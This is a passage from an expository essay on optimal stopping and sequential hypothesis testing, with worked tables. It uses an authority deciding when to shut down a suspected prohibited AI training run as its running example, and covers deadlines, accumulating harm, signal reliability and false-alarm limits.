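In week 4, waiting loses 4 × 0.35x = 1.4x from runs that finish before the last signal. If that signal is positive, the authority will act, which adds 0.3 for the innocent sites with misleading positives. If it is negative, the authority will leave the site alone, which adds 0.7 × 4 × (3/7) × 0.65x = 0.78x. The total is 0.3 + 2.18x, and it equals 1, the loss from acting now, when x = 0.321. That is a probability of 24.3 percent, compared with 36.8 percent when the finish date was certain. Working back in the same way gives the thresholds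 for the other weeks:

| Week | Hazard for the coming week | Chance that a real run is still unfinished | Live-run threshold | Ever-violated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 95.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
| 2 | 10% | 90.3% | 35.9% | 38.3% |
| 3 | 20% | 81.2% | 28.5% | 32.9% |
| 4 | 35% | 65.0% | 24.3% | 33.1% |
| 5 | 100% | 42.2% | 20.0% | 37.2% |

The live-run threshold still falls to the static threshold, but it starts far below the 94.5 percent required when the finish date is certain. This is partly because runs now finish sooner on average, around week 4 instead of just after week 5. But a certain finish just after week 4 would still give a threshold of 88.1 percent in week 0, so most of the difference comes from the uncertainty. When the date is certain, an authority can collect early signals at no risk. With these hazards, an authority at 60 percent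 in week 0 has a 3 percent chance of letting a real run finish if it waits through the first week.

Acting early can therefore be strictly better than waiting. When the finish date was certain and monitoring was free, always waiting until week 5 did as well as any other policy. With an uncertain date, starting from 10 percent with these hazards, it has an expected loss of 0.34, compared with 0.28 for the best policy and 0.40 for never acting. Always waiting until week 5 thus achieves only about half of the possible reduction in loss.

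Even the best policy performs much worse than it did when the finish date was known. It stops 48 percent of real runs in time, down from 84 percent, and acts against 8 percent of innocent sites, down from 16 percent. Many real runs finish before the evidence against them is strong enough, and by week 5 too few remain to justify acting when positive signals only slightly outnumber negative ones.

### Whether there was a run and whether it is still going

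The last two columns of the table refer to different probabilities. The ever-violated probability is the probability that a prohibited run has existed, finished or not. The live-run probability is the probability that an unfinished run exists, excluding cases where the run has already finished.

Suppose that by week 5 the evidence points to 592 real runs for every 1,000 innocent sites, so the ever-violated probability is 37.2 percent. Only 42.2 percent of the real runs, or 250, are still going, and the authority can do nothing about the other 342. Its decision affects 250 unfinished runs and 1,000 innocent sites, so the live-run probability is 20 percent. Acting in all these cases would avert 250 × 4 = 1,000 units of damage and cause 1,000 false alarms at a loss of 1 unit each, so the authority would break even.

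From week 3 onwards, the authority needs less confidence that there is a run it can still stop, but more confidence that there was ever a run. The first threshold falls because the deadline is approaching, and the second, the ever-violated threshold, is pushed up because a growing share of real runs are already over. This upward effect is the stronger one in weeks 4 and 5, and the ever-violated threshold rises from 32.9 to 37.2 percent.

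This can reverse a decision. Suppose the authority that started at 10 percent has seen one more positive than negative by week 5, which puts the probability that there was ever a violation at 20.6 percent. It should act if the finish date is certain, but with these hazards the probability that a run is still live is only 9.9 percent, so it should leave the site alone. An official who argued for intervening because "time is running out" would be overlooking that a run, if there was one, has probably already finished.

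An authority that treats the finish date as certain can also wait when it should act. Suppose it starts at 20 percent and its first two signals are positive, so that its ever-violated probability is 57.6 percent in week 2. If the date were certain, it should wait. With these hazards it should act at once, because its live-run probability is 55.1 percent, above the threshold of 35.9 percent.

These calculations assume that intervening after a run has finished does no harm, since the site did break the rule. Some interventions would still do harm, for example by shutting down services the public relied on. If intervening against a finished run were as bad as a false alarm, the ever-violated threshold in week 5 would be 47.4 percent instead of 37.2 percent.

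The authority can follow the best policy without knowing whether the run has finished. Ekström and Wang prove that seeing the deadline pass gives an observer no advantage if nothing the observer does afterwards affects the outcome. The authority can instead calculate the chance that a real run is still going and adjust its evidence accordingly.

If the authority would notice the finish, perhaps because the developer would release the model, each week without a release is evidence against a run. An authority that starts with a 30 percent probability of a run and receives no other information would be at 15.3 percent after five weeks. The same thing happens in Ekström and Wang's version of sequential testing, where the deadline exists under only one of the two hypotheses. Its arrival proves that hypothesis, and every day without it makes the other more likely.

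### Why the live-run threshold falls

With a known deadline, the threshold couldn't rise as the deadline approached, because an authority with more time can do at least as well as one with less. The live-run threshold also can't rise over time if the hazard never falls, because a real run that is still going is then at least as likely to finish in a later week as in an earlier one.

The same reasoning works in continuous time, where the stakes can also vary. Let c₁(t) be the benefit of acting at time t if the suspicion was ever true, and c₀(t) the loss from acting at time t if it was always false. If p is the ever-violated probability, acting at t has an expected net benefit of

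c₁(t) · p − c₀(t) · (1 − p)

For the authority, c₀ is F at every date, and c₁ is M times the chance that a real run is still unfinished. The ratio to watch is c₁p / (c₀(1 − p)), the odds of a violation weighted by the value of acting, c₁ / c₀.

The threshold on these weighted odds never rises if the ratio c₁/c₀ shrinks at a proportional rate that never slows down, and either c₀ or c₁ does too. A constant counts as shrinking at a steady rate of zero. Because F is constant, both versions of this condition reduce, for the authority, to the requirement that the hazard never falls.

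The second set also guarantees that the threshold moves without jumps and ends at the break-even point, if c₁ is always shrinking and some real runs might still be unfinished at the last date. At break-even the weighted odds equal 1, so the live-run odds equal F/M and the live-run threshold is F/(F + M). These results don't constrain the threshold on p itself, because to get p from the live-run odds the authority has to divide by the chance that a real run is still going, and that chance keeps shrinking.

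Ekström and Wang's hiring problem shows the same split with a constant hazard. They solve it by treating it as an American call option, which lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price, with the live odds in place of the share price. For the authority, the fixed price would be F/M. The hazard would act like a dividend, because it takes value from the live odds every week and only exercising the option stops the loss. Without a dividend, exercising a call early is never better than waiting.

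Their solution has a simple form if innocent sites never drop out and there is no discounting:

threshold on the live-run odds = (F/M) × (1 + ω²/2λ)

Here λ is the hazard per unit of time, and ω measures how clearly the evidence separates the two hypotheses. If the suspicion is true, the log odds grow at an average rate of ω²/2, and the run lasts 1/λ on average. The authority can therefore expect the evidence to raise the log odds by ω²/2λ before the run finishes. The threshold is close to the static one when this amount is near zero, and much higher when it is large.

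The weekly signal in the example adds an average of 0.34 to the log odds if there is a run. For a continuous stream of evidence that accumulates at the same rate, the live-run threshold stays constant at 66 percent if the hazard is 5 percent per week, and at 33 percent if the hazard is 35 percent. But at the 5 percent hazard, the ever-violated threshold rises from 66 percent at the start to 84 percent after 20 weeks and 96 percent after a year. An authority that has waited a year without knowing whether the run has finished must therefore be nearly certain that there was one before it acts.

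Whether the threshold rises or falls depends on which hypothesis makes the deadline more likely to arrive. In another of Ekström and Wang's examples, an investor has sold borrowed shares and must buy them back later. The investor wants to buy quickly if the share price is on a rising trend, but the lender may recall the shares, and is more likely to do so if the trend is poor. Each week without a recall is therefore evidence of a rising trend. If the investor combines it with the evidence from the share price, the threshold on the combined odds stays level. The threshold on the odds from the price alone falls exponentially, because the lack of a recall supplies more and more of the evidence.

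### Finish dates with two peaks

Suppose the authority believes that the developer is using one of two clusters, each equally likely. On the larger cluster, the run would finish between weeks 1 and 2. On the smaller one, it would finish just after week 5. The hazard is then 50 percent for the week after week 1, and zero for the other weeks before the end. This is the kind of deadline that Frazier and Yu's second condition excludes. The recursion gives these live-run thresholds:

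| Week | Hazard for the coming week | Live-run threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 44.2% |
| 1 | 50% | 25.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 76.1% |
| 3 | 0% | 57.6% |
| 4 | 0% | 36.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 20.0% |

The threshold falls as the first possible finish date approaches, triples once that date has passed, and then falls again. An authority that puts the probability of a violation at 30 percent in week 1 should act. If it doesn't and the next signal is positive, the probability that a violation has occurred rises to 50 percent, but the probability that a run is still under way in week 2 is only 33.3 percent, so the authority should now wait. A run on the larger cluster would already have finished, and if the run is on the smaller one, three more signals will arrive before the authority has to decide.

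An authority that replaced the two dates with their average, between weeks 3 and 4, would demand too much evidence before the first date and too little just after it. The rise in the threshold may also be hard to defend in public. The authority would have to explain why it would have intervened on weaker evidence a week earlier, and that explanation depends on a finish date it could only estimate.

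### When the loss from a false alarm changes

Suppose the five hazards stay at their original values, but an important customer will leave the data centre just before week 5, which would halve the loss from a mistaken shutdown. The live-run threshold in week 5 becomes 11.1 percent. In week 4 it is 28.1 percent instead of 24.3, because a mistaken shutdown would do less damage a week later, which gives the authority a new reason to wait.

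If the loss from a mistake were going to double before week 5, perhaps because the site was about to take on hospital systems, the threshold would rise at the end, from 20 percent in week 4 to 33.3 percent in week 5. The authority would have to treat week 4 as its last good opportunity, even though it could still act in week 5.

In continuous time, the ever-violated threshold can take many shapes, depending on how quickly the two kinds of stakes shrink. Suppose innocent sites may drop out too, so that by the last date c₀ has decayed exponentially to 67 percent of its starting value and c₁ to 37 percent. The threshold can then rise for most of the period and drop steeply just before the end. If c₁ shrinks slowly enough compared with c₀, the threshold never rises. If the stakes change in sudden steps, the threshold jumps up when many real runs are likely to have just finished and drops suddenly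 when false alarms have just become less harmful.

Raising the stakes usually lowers the threshold, but not if the same change also makes the evidence clearer. A larger prohibited run might do more harm when finished, which is a reason to act sooner. But it might also draw more power and be easier to distinguish from ordinary computing, so another week of readings would remove more of the doubt. The authority could then be right to demand stronger evidence against a large run than against a small one, if both had the same hazards.

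## When harm builds up before the finish

In the examples so far, a prohibited run does all its damage when it finishes. Some runs may do damage before they finish, for instance because a partly trained model is already useful to its developer. Stopping such a run in week 4 prevents less damage than stopping it in week 1.

This gives the passage of time a second effect. As the deadline nears, the authority has less left to learn, which lowers the threshold. But it also has less harm left to avert, while a mistaken intervention is as damaging as ever, which raises the threshold. In odds, the two effects multiply:

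threshold odds = (F / harm still avertable) × waiting factor

The fraction is the static threshold, expressed as odds, for an authority that must make its final decision that week. The waiting factor is how many times higher the odds must be because the authority can still wait. It is 1 at the deadline and at least 1 before then. From one week to the next, the threshold falls only if the waiting factor shrinks by a larger proportion than the avertable harm does.

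Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues (2025), in *Grab It Before It's Gone*, proved the continuous-time result on weighted odds described earlier. By that result, the waiting factor can't rise if F is constant and the avertable harm shrinks at a proportional rate that never falls.

### A run that does damage every week

Suppose that no run finishes before week 5, but a real run does 0.5 units of damage every week. Of the original 4 units, the authority can still avert 3.5 in week 1, 3 in week 2, and so on down to 1.5 in week 5. The recursion becomes

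W₅(x) = min(1, 1.5x)

W(x) = min(1, 0.5x + 0.3 · Wnext(7x/3) + 0.7 · Wnext(3x/7))

The new term, 0.5x, is the damage that x real runs do during one week of waiting. All of these runs are still going, so the live-run and ever-violated probabilities are equal.

In week 4, the loss from waiting is 0.5x + 0.3 + 0.7 × 1.5 × 3x/7, or 0.3 + 0.95x. This equals 1 when x = 0.737, a probability of 42.4 percent. Working back as before gives the other weeks:

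| Week | Harm still avertable | Static threshold | Waiting factor | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 20.0% | 2.24 | 35.9% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 22.2% | 2.02 | 36.5% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 25.0% | 1.86 | 38.2% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 28.6% | 1.59 | 38.9% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 33.3% | 1.47 | 42.4% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 40.0% | 1.00 | 40.0% |

The waiting factor falls every week, as it did when the only loss came at the finish. Until week 4 the avertable harm falls faster than the waiting factor, so the threshold rises. In the last week the avertable harm falls by a quarter and the waiting factor by about a third, so the threshold falls slightly.

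An authority at 37 percent should therefore act in week 0 or 1, but not later. If the finish date is known and no damage occurs before it, the same authority should instead wait until week 4 and then act.

At 41 percent, the authority should act in every week except week 4. A week's delay does the same damage in week 3 as in week 4, but a misleading negative signal does more harm in week 3 because it could let a real run do another 2 units of damage, compared with 1.5 in week 4. By week 4 a last check is worth the harm it risks, and in week 5 there are no more checks to wait for.

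*On the monotonicity of the stopping boundary for time-inhomogeneous optimal stopping problems* (2023) separates the effects differently. It takes the value of the best plan and subtracts the payoff from stopping now, which leaves the gain from being able to continue. If that gain never grows with time, the boundary moves in only one direction. Here the gain does grow, since at 40 percent the authority gains nothing by waiting in weeks 0 to 3 but gains 0.04 by waiting in week 4.

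Weekly damage also makes the authority's job much harder. Starting from 10 percent, the best policy has an expected loss of 0.32, compared with 0.40 for never acting and 0.35 for always waiting until week 5. It stops 56 percent of real runs, but it stops many of them late, so it prevents only about 30 percent of the damage that real runs would have done.

### The level of the threshold and its direction

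Weekly damage is a reason to hurry, and it lowers the threshold in every week before week 5. It also makes the threshold rise over time, because it lowers the early thresholds most. If a real run did only the final 1.5 units of damage, the threshold would be 97.9 percent in week 0 and 60.9 percent in week 4. Adding half a unit of damage per week brings these down to 35.9 and 42.4 percent. The drop is larger in week 0 because waiting then could mean five weeks of damage, compared with only one in week 4.

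Liang (2026), in *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models*, proved the general version of the first point, that if the losses from the final decision stay fixed, a larger penalty for delay shrinks the continuation region and leads to earlier action. Where a single alarm threshold exists, the larger penalty lowers it. In Liang's worked case, a process starts out innocent and may turn bad at an unknown moment, and delay is penalized only after it has turned. The computed threshold falls as the penalty rises. These results compare two problems with different penalties, and don't show whether the threshold in either problem rises or falls over time.

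The threshold falls over the last week if the damage done in that week is less than 0.4 times the harm left at the end, where 0.4 is the difference between the chances of a positive signal with a run (0.7) and without one (0.3). If an authority in week 4 has odds of 2/3, the threshold odds for week 5, and acts, its loss per innocent site is 1. One more signal would reduce that to 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, which is 0.4 less, while the week's damage would add 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.33. Waiting is better, so the threshold must be higher in week 4 than in week 5. If a run did 0.6 units of damage in the last week, with 1.5 still left, the threshold would be 40 percent in both weeks. With more damage than that, the threshold would rise all the way to the deadline.

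### How the size of the losses changes the direction

Zhang, Moustakides and Poor (2016), in *Opportunistic Detection Rules*, studied this kind of one-sided test in general. Their observer can raise an alarm after any sample, but can dismiss the suspicion only after the last one. Delay adds to the loss only if the alarm would be justified. The reasoning is that an abnormal condition needs attention quickly, while there is no hurry to confirm that everything is normal. The observer minimises

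(1 − π)c₀ × P(false alarm) + πc₁ × P(miss) + c × (expected number of samples if the suspicion is true)

Here π is the prior probability that the suspicion is true, c₀ and c₁ are the losses from a false alarm and a miss, and c is the loss from delay per sample. The weekly-damage example has the same recursion, with (1 − π)c₀ = 1, πc₁ = 1.5 and c = 0.5.

Zhang and his co-authors give numerical examples in which each sample comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 if the suspicion is true or 0 if it is false. The observer can take at most 50 samples, the prior is 50 percent and the delay cost is 1. The two error costs are equal, and the examples set both to 2, then 10, then 20.

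The formula multiplies the error costs by the prior but not the delay cost. With error costs of 2, one sample's delay therefore adds as much to the loss as missing a violation altogether. Solving the recursion for a distant deadline gives the thresholds in the third column:

| Error costs | One sample's delay, relative to a miss | Threshold far from the deadline | Threshold at the last sample | Course over time |
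|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | about 22% | 50% | rises |
| 10 | 0.2 | about 58% | 50% | rises slightly, then falls |
| 20 | 0.1 | about 74% | 50% | falls |

When either error adds 2 to the loss, delay is the main danger early on. An undetected violation could add to the loss for dozens more samples, so the observer should raise the alarm on quite weak evidence. At the last sample, the losses from delay are in the past, so the observer only has to weigh one error against the other, and the threshold is 50 percent. When either error adds 20, delay does little harm compared with a mistake, so the observer should wait for strong evidence while more samples are coming.

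The case in between shows both effects in turn. A few samples before the end, the deadline limits how much more delay can add to the loss, so waiting becomes slightly more attractive and the threshold rises by about a point. Over the last samples, the observer has less left to learn and the threshold drops to 50 percent. The last-week test fits this pattern. For these normal samples the critical ratio is 0.38 instead of 0.4, and only the example with error costs of 2 exceeds it.

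In all three examples, Zhang and colleagues found that the threshold settles within ten samples, counting back from the deadline. An observer far from the deadline will probably decide long before it arrives. If there is a violation, an observer exactly at the settled threshold who keeps sampling will be at or above it again after 1.9 samples on average. If there is no violation, waiting adds nothing to the loss. Either way, it hardly matters whether the deadline is 30 or 40 samples away.

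The authority receives only five signals, so it is in this final stretch from the start. If a real run kept doing half a unit of damage per week and the deadline were very distant, the threshold would settle at 31.4 percent. With five weeks left, it is already 35.9 percent.

### An interruption that forces a decision

In a second version of the problem, the observer doesn't know which sample will be the last. After each sample there is a constant chance, 5 percent in the paper's example, that no more will come and the observer must decide at once, perhaps because the equipment fails or a superior demands an answer.

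The observer then needs only two thresholds. While more samples may come, the observer uses a running threshold, which stays constant for the same reason as under a constant hazard. When the interruption comes, the observer switches to a terminal threshold, which is the static threshold.

The running threshold can be above or below the terminal one. When Zhang and his co-authors raised the penalties for both kinds of error from 0.2 to 16, the running threshold rose almost in proportion, from below the terminal threshold to above it. The running threshold can't be lower than the terminal one if the expected delay before an interruption adds less to the loss than a miss would. If each sample has a 5 percent chance of interruption, the expected delay is 19 samples.

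If the running threshold is the lower of the two, an interruption makes the observer demand more evidence. A probability between the two thresholds would normally justify an alarm, because an undetected violation would keep adding to the loss. After the interruption, the formula includes no further loss from delay, so the same probability no longer justifies an alarm.

The interruption ends the observation, but the observer can still act. A minister who demands a final recommendation by tomorrow puts the authority in the same position. The end of a training run is different because it also ends the authority's chance to stop the run.

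### Three meanings of a rising cost of waiting

An official who says that waiting gets worse each week might mean that the risk of losing everything is rising, because a real run is more likely to finish in the coming week than it was in the last. That loss hasn't happened yet, so acting now prevents it. A rising risk therefore lowers the live-run threshold, as it did when the hazards rose from 5 to 35 percent.

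The official might instead mean that the damage is mounting. After four weeks at half a unit per week, a real run has done 2 units of damage. The authority can't undo that damage by acting, so it isn't a reason to act. Preventing another half unit next week is a reason, but it was an equally strong one in week 0. Only 2 of the 4 units can now be prevented, which raises the static threshold from 20 to 33.3 percent.

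The risk of an early finish and steady damage can produce the same average loss but move the threshold in opposite directions. Suppose a real run does no damage until it finishes, and it has a one-in-eight chance of finishing in each of the first five weeks. Otherwise it finishes just after week 5. The harm that can still be averted again falls by an average of half a unit per week, so the thresholds on the ever-violated probability are the same as in the weekly-damage table and mostly rise. But the thresholds on the live-run probability fall throughout, from 35.9 percent to 33.5, 31.7, 28.5, 26.9 and 20 percent. Unlike a run that does steady damage, a run that has finished unseen can no longer be stopped, even though the evidence for it remains.

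The damage may also accelerate, for example because the model becomes more useful as training goes on. The hazards of 5 to 35 percent reduce the harm still avertable by an average of 0.20, 0.19, 0.36, 0.65 and 0.91 units in the five weeks. A run certain to do that much damage each week would have the ever-violated threshold from the earlier table. That threshold falls until week 3, because next week's damage keeps growing, and then rises, because little avertable harm remains.

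Finally, the official might mean that the response works less well when it comes late. Perhaps the run does no damage until it finishes, but the developer keeps copying the partly trained model to other sites, so shutting down the data centre averts half a unit less damage each week. The thresholds are then the same as in the weekly-damage table. Similarly, in Campbell and colleagues' framework, it makes no difference whether a payoff shrinks because the opportunity may vanish or for other reasons.

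The authority can't undo damage already done, but it may be able to improve its response. If it found a response that still averted all 4 units of harm in week 5, the threshold would again fall from 94.5 to 20 percent.

A sudden loss of effectiveness acts like an earlier deadline. Suppose that intervening averts 4 units up to week 3 and only 1 unit after that. The thresholds for weeks 0 to 5 are then 76.7, 58.5, 37.7, 20.6, 70 and 50 percent. Week 3 is the last chance to avert 4 units, so the threshold falls almost to the static 20 percent. It rises to 70 percent the following week.

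A late response may also do more harm to the innocent, for example if the authority has to shut down several sites instead of one. In one of Campbell and colleagues' examples, the loss from acting wrongly triples by the deadline, while the benefit from acting correctly falls to 14 percent of its original value. As a result, the static threshold rises from 10 to 71 percent.

All of this assumes an authority that weighs the two kinds of mistake against each other. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between a hard deadline and a reward that fades with delay, but it caps the probability of a false alarm in advance. The test works like a gambler's series of bets against the suspect's innocence, and it raises the alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches a set amount. The size of the bets depends on whether there is a hard deadline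 or a fading reward, but the amount of wealth required does not.

The cost that matters is the cost per unit of information, which can rise even when the weekly cost stays flat. Campbell and Engelund convert one to the other by measuring time by how much information has arrived instead of by the calendar. Suppose the analysts cost the same every week, but the developer is getting better at disguising the site's power use. Each week of watching then reveals less for the same money, and the threshold falls faster than it would if the signals had stayed as clear.

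## Thresholds that fall for other reasons

An authority's threshold can fall without a deadline if the authority doesn't know how good its signals are. It will take a long series of mixed results as a sign that the signals are poor, and so expect to learn less from further watching, even if nothing at the site has changed. A fixed limit on false alarms can also produce a falling threshold, because the designer of the test may allow most of the permitted false alarms near the end. Someone who saw only the thresholds could mistake either case for the effect of a deadline.

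### Signals of unknown strength

Suppose the weekly signal comes from a source that may or may not work. A working source gives a positive signal with probability 0.9 if there is a run and 0.1 if there is none. A broken source gives a positive signal half the time whether or not there is a run. If the authority thinks the source is equally likely to be working or broken, the first signal is positive with probability 0.7 if there is a run and 0.3 if there is none, the same probabilities as for the signal used so far.

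The later signals are different because the earlier ones also contain information about whether the source works. A working source rarely contradicts itself, giving a positive followed by a negative with probability 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a broken source. Each such pair multiplies the odds that the source works by 0.36 but does not change the probability of a training run.

| Signals so far | Chance that the source works | Likelihood ratio of another positive | Gain from one more signal at 20% |
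|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 2.33 | 0.32 |
| 1 positive, 1 negative | 26.5% | 1.54 | 0.17 |
| 2 positive, 2 negative | 11.5% | 1.20 | 0.07 |
| 3 positive, 3 negative | 4.5% | 1.07 | 0.03 |

The last column shows how much one more signal would reduce an authority's expected loss at the static threshold of 20 percent, where the reduction is largest. After six mixed signals, the reduction is less than a tenth of what it was at the start.

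Now suppose that each signal adds 0.05 to the loss, as in the earlier example of Wald's test, and that there is no deadline. At the start, an authority at 50 percent should keep watching. If it acts on the first positive and drops the suspicion after four straight negatives, its expected loss is 0.487, including the 0.05 for each signal, compared with 0.5 if it acts at once.

After three positives and three negatives, the authority is still at 50 percent, but it should now act. The source has only a 4.5 percent chance of working. Even if a working source revealed the truth immediately, the expected gain could not exceed 0.036 at any probability of a run, which is less than the cost of a single signal. The threshold has fallen from above 50 percent to the static 20 percent in six weeks. An authority that started at 10 percent should drop the suspicion after the same six signals. If either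 authority had known that its signal was right 70 percent of the time, its threshold would have stayed constant, as in Wald's test.

This effect depends on the cost of watching. If watching were free and there were no deadline, even a source that was probably broken would be worth watching. A deadline, by contrast, lowers the threshold even when watching is free.

Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget (2016), in *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making*, found the same narrowing for a diner choosing between two lunches. The diner gradually learns how good each would be and loses a little for every second spent thinking. New information makes the estimates much more certain at first but adds almost nothing later, and if the two dishes still look equally good after long thought, they probably are. In their numerical solutions, the boundaries move towards each other over time, even though the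 diner has no deadline.

The diner also has a reason to stop that the authority lacks, because choosing the worse of two nearly equal dishes does little harm. A mistaken shutdown does just as much damage when the evidence was closely balanced.

*Bayesian sequential composite hypothesis testing in discrete time* shows that the boundaries can narrow without this extra reason. An observer tests whether an unknown quantity lies above or below a cut-off. Each observation carries a penalty, and the penalty for a wrong answer is the same however close the quantity is to the cut-off. Suppose the quantity is the long-run share of positive readings at a site, the cut-off is one half, and every share is equally likely at first. The probability that the share exceeds one half is about 89 percent after seven positives in 10 readings, and also after 519 in 1,000.

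After 10 readings, the share could easily be 70 or 80 percent, so more readings might soon settle the question. The next reading will move the probability to either 93 or 81 percent. After 1,000 readings, the share must be very close to one half, and the next reading will move the probability by less than a percentage point. Further readings cost as much as before but are much less likely to change the decision.

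The paper's proof makes this precise by holding the probability fixed and showing that the chance that the quantity lies far from the cut-off falls as observations accumulate. A case that is still undecided after many observations is therefore likely to be a hard one, with the quantity close to the cut-off. This explains the apparent paradox that the expected loss at a given probability can be higher after more observations.

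The paper proves that the boundaries narrow, whatever the observer believed at the start, for yes-or-no observations and for normally distributed observations with an unknown mean. It also covers some other distributions under restrictive conditions. It conjectures that the result holds for every distribution in the exponential family, the broad class it studies, and reports finding no counterexample.

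Psychologists have used the same idea to explain quick decisions about what people see. In *Of monkeys and men* (2015), Boehm, Hawkins and colleagues review this work, including a 2012 model by Drugowitsch and colleagues. In many of these experiments, the strength of the signal varies from trial to trial, and some trials contain only noise. A participant who has watched for a long time without reaching a conclusion is probably on a difficult trial, and may do better to guess and move on to one with a clearer signal. An authority with many suspected sites and few analysts is in a similar position, except that a wrong guess could do harm.

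However, the 2012 model doesn't isolate the effect of unknown signal strength because, as Boehm and colleagues describe it, the model also assumes that the penalty for gathering evidence grows as a decision goes on. That growing penalty would lower the threshold by itself.

### What an uncertain source changes for the authority

An authority that knows only the average quality of its source can't treat each signal as if it had that quality. In the original example, which has a known finish date and a starting probability of 10 percent, three positives in a row raise the probability to 58.5 percent, just high enough to act in week 3. If the source is equally likely to be working or broken, the same three positives raise it only to 43.0 percent, because a broken source gives three positives fairly often. Two later negatives would lower it to 11.8 percent, so the authority should wait.

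Uncertainty about the source therefore makes a one-sided record less convincing and a long mixed record less worth extending. The authority could reduce that uncertainty by testing the source on sites whose activity it already knows, though such a test would not give it more time before a deadline. If a test showed that the source worked, an authority at 50 percent should go back to watching, because one more signal would reduce its expected loss from 0.5 to 0.3, including the cost of 0.05.

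### Limits on false alarms

So far the authority has set its threshold by weighing F against M. Many statistical tests are instead designed to detect as many real cases as possible while keeping the probability of a false alarm within a set limit. Whether an authority should limit false accusations this way is a separate question, but the threshold in such a test can also fall, for different reasons.

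Each time the authority checks the evidence, an innocent site has another chance to look guilty by chance. Suppose the weekly signal is a number, such as the excess in a site's power use, instead of a yes or a no. At an innocent site, it varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If there is a run, it varies around 0.82, so on average it adds as much to the log odds as the yes-or-no signal. To judge several readings together, the authority adds them and divides by the square root of their number. At an innocent site, this score also has a standard deviation of 1.

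An innocent site has a 2.5 percent chance of scoring above 1.96 at any single look. If the authority looks weekly for five weeks and acts the first time the score passes 1.96, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 7 percent. If it kept looking forever, a false alarm would be certain.

To keep the total at 2.5 percent, the authority has to demand a higher score on at least some of the five looks. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they check a trial's results before it ends, and they commonly use one of two solutions. Pocock's boundary requires the same score every time. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary starts very high and ends only slightly above 1.96. The second and third columns below show the standard values for five equally spaced looks. The last two columns show the corresponding probabilities of a run for an authority that starts at 10 percent.

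| Week | Pocock score | O'Brien-Fleming score | Pocock, as a probability | O'Brien-Fleming, as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 36.6% | 77.2% |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 48.4% | 70.7% |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 55.6% | 63.2% |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 60.4% | 55.1% |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 63.4% | 46.6% |

The O'Brien-Fleming boundary falls because it allows almost none of the permitted false alarms early on. An innocent site has about a 1 in 400,000 chance of scoring above the boundary in week 1, and about a 1 in 50 chance in week 5. Allowing more false alarms later makes sense because real runs and innocent sites are easiest to tell apart when all five readings are in, so the test catches more real runs for the same number of false alarms.

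Error spending is a general version of the same method. Before the first look, the authority decides how much of the 2.5 percent it may use by each stage of the investigation. At each look, it calculates the threshold score that uses exactly the amount released since the previous look. This lets it choose the dates of the looks as it goes along, provided the evidence so far doesn't influence the choice.

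The threshold, in the sense used so far, can change even when the required score stays the same. Pocock's boundary stays at 2.41, but the corresponding probability rises from 36.6 to 63.4 percent. If there is a run, the total excess in the readings should grow each week, so a score of 2.41 from five readings is stronger evidence than the same score from one.

The main difference from the deadline effect is that these calculations don't use F or M. If a finished run became twice as harmful, the static threshold would fall, but the table would stay the same. In week 5, an authority at 40 percent would still have to leave the site alone under either boundary, even though acting would have a much lower expected loss.

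A known end date also affects a test that limits false alarms, but in a different way. With a required lead of three positives, the chance of ever acting against an innocent site is 7.9 percent, but it falls to 4.4 percent if the authority stops watching after five signals. The difference is the chance of a false alarm in later weeks, which the required lead no longer needs to protect against.

Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses*, ran into this problem in simulations of a cancer trial with ten groups of up to 31 patients each. A threshold designed for unlimited monitoring produced only a third to two fifths of the permitted errors. They could lower the threshold by 40 to 52 percent by calculating it for the trial's actual length. The reduction was the same at every look, so knowing the end date made the threshold lower but did not make it fall over time.

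### Two tests with opposite rules at the deadline

Dubey and Huo also report a result that looks like the reverse of the deadline effect. In their problem, the best test never raises an alarm at the deadline. Clerico and colleagues find that with normally distributed evidence, the best test never raises an alarm before the deadline. Both papers assume a last date and a limit on the probability of a false alarm. They reach opposite conclusions because they reward tests for different things.

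In the hard-deadline version of Clerico and colleagues' problem, catching a real violation earns the same reward on any date up to the deadline and nothing afterwards. The best test first chooses which complete records would justify an alarm, so that it catches as many real violations as possible while keeping false alarms within the allowed limit. It then raises the alarm as soon as the readings so far guarantee that the complete record will be one of these. If the readings are normally distributed, the last one could reverse any lead, so the test can't raise an alarm until it has that reading.

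With yes-or-no signals, the authority can decide slightly sooner. Given five weekly signals and a limit of 3.1 percent, it should act if at least four are positive. It can act in week 4 if the first four are all positive, because the fifth can't change the verdict. After three positives in three weeks it must wait, because two negatives would still clear the site. This test catches 53 percent of real runs.

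Acting in week 3 would bring no extra reward, and it would use up some of the permitted false alarms on sites that the last two signals might have cleared. Waiting was just as harmless in the original example, where the finish date was certain and monitoring was free.

Dubey and Huo reject this kind of reward because it never gives an observer a reason to stop early. They reward the number of observations saved instead. An alarm after t of N possible observations saves N − t, so an alarm after the last one saves nothing. For a single stream of evidence, the observer maximises

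(expected observations saved if the suspicion is true) − κ × (probability of a false alarm)

where κ is the price of a false alarm, set high enough to respect the limit. If E is the likelihood ratio of all the evidence so far, stopping is worth E(N − t) − κ. As t approaches N, the first term shrinks but the price stays the same, so the observer needs stronger evidence to justify stopping. At the deadline the first term is zero, and no evidence is strong enough.

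With the yes-or-no weekly signal, five possible observations and κ = 15, an authority that starts at 10 percent has thresholds of 38, 42, 47 and 62.5 percent in weeks 1 to 4, and can't act in week 5. It acts only if the first three signals are positive. Its false-alarm rate is 2.7 percent, close to that of the other test, but it catches only 34 percent of real runs. If the signals are positive, positive, negative, positive, positive, the other test acts in week 5 and this one never does.

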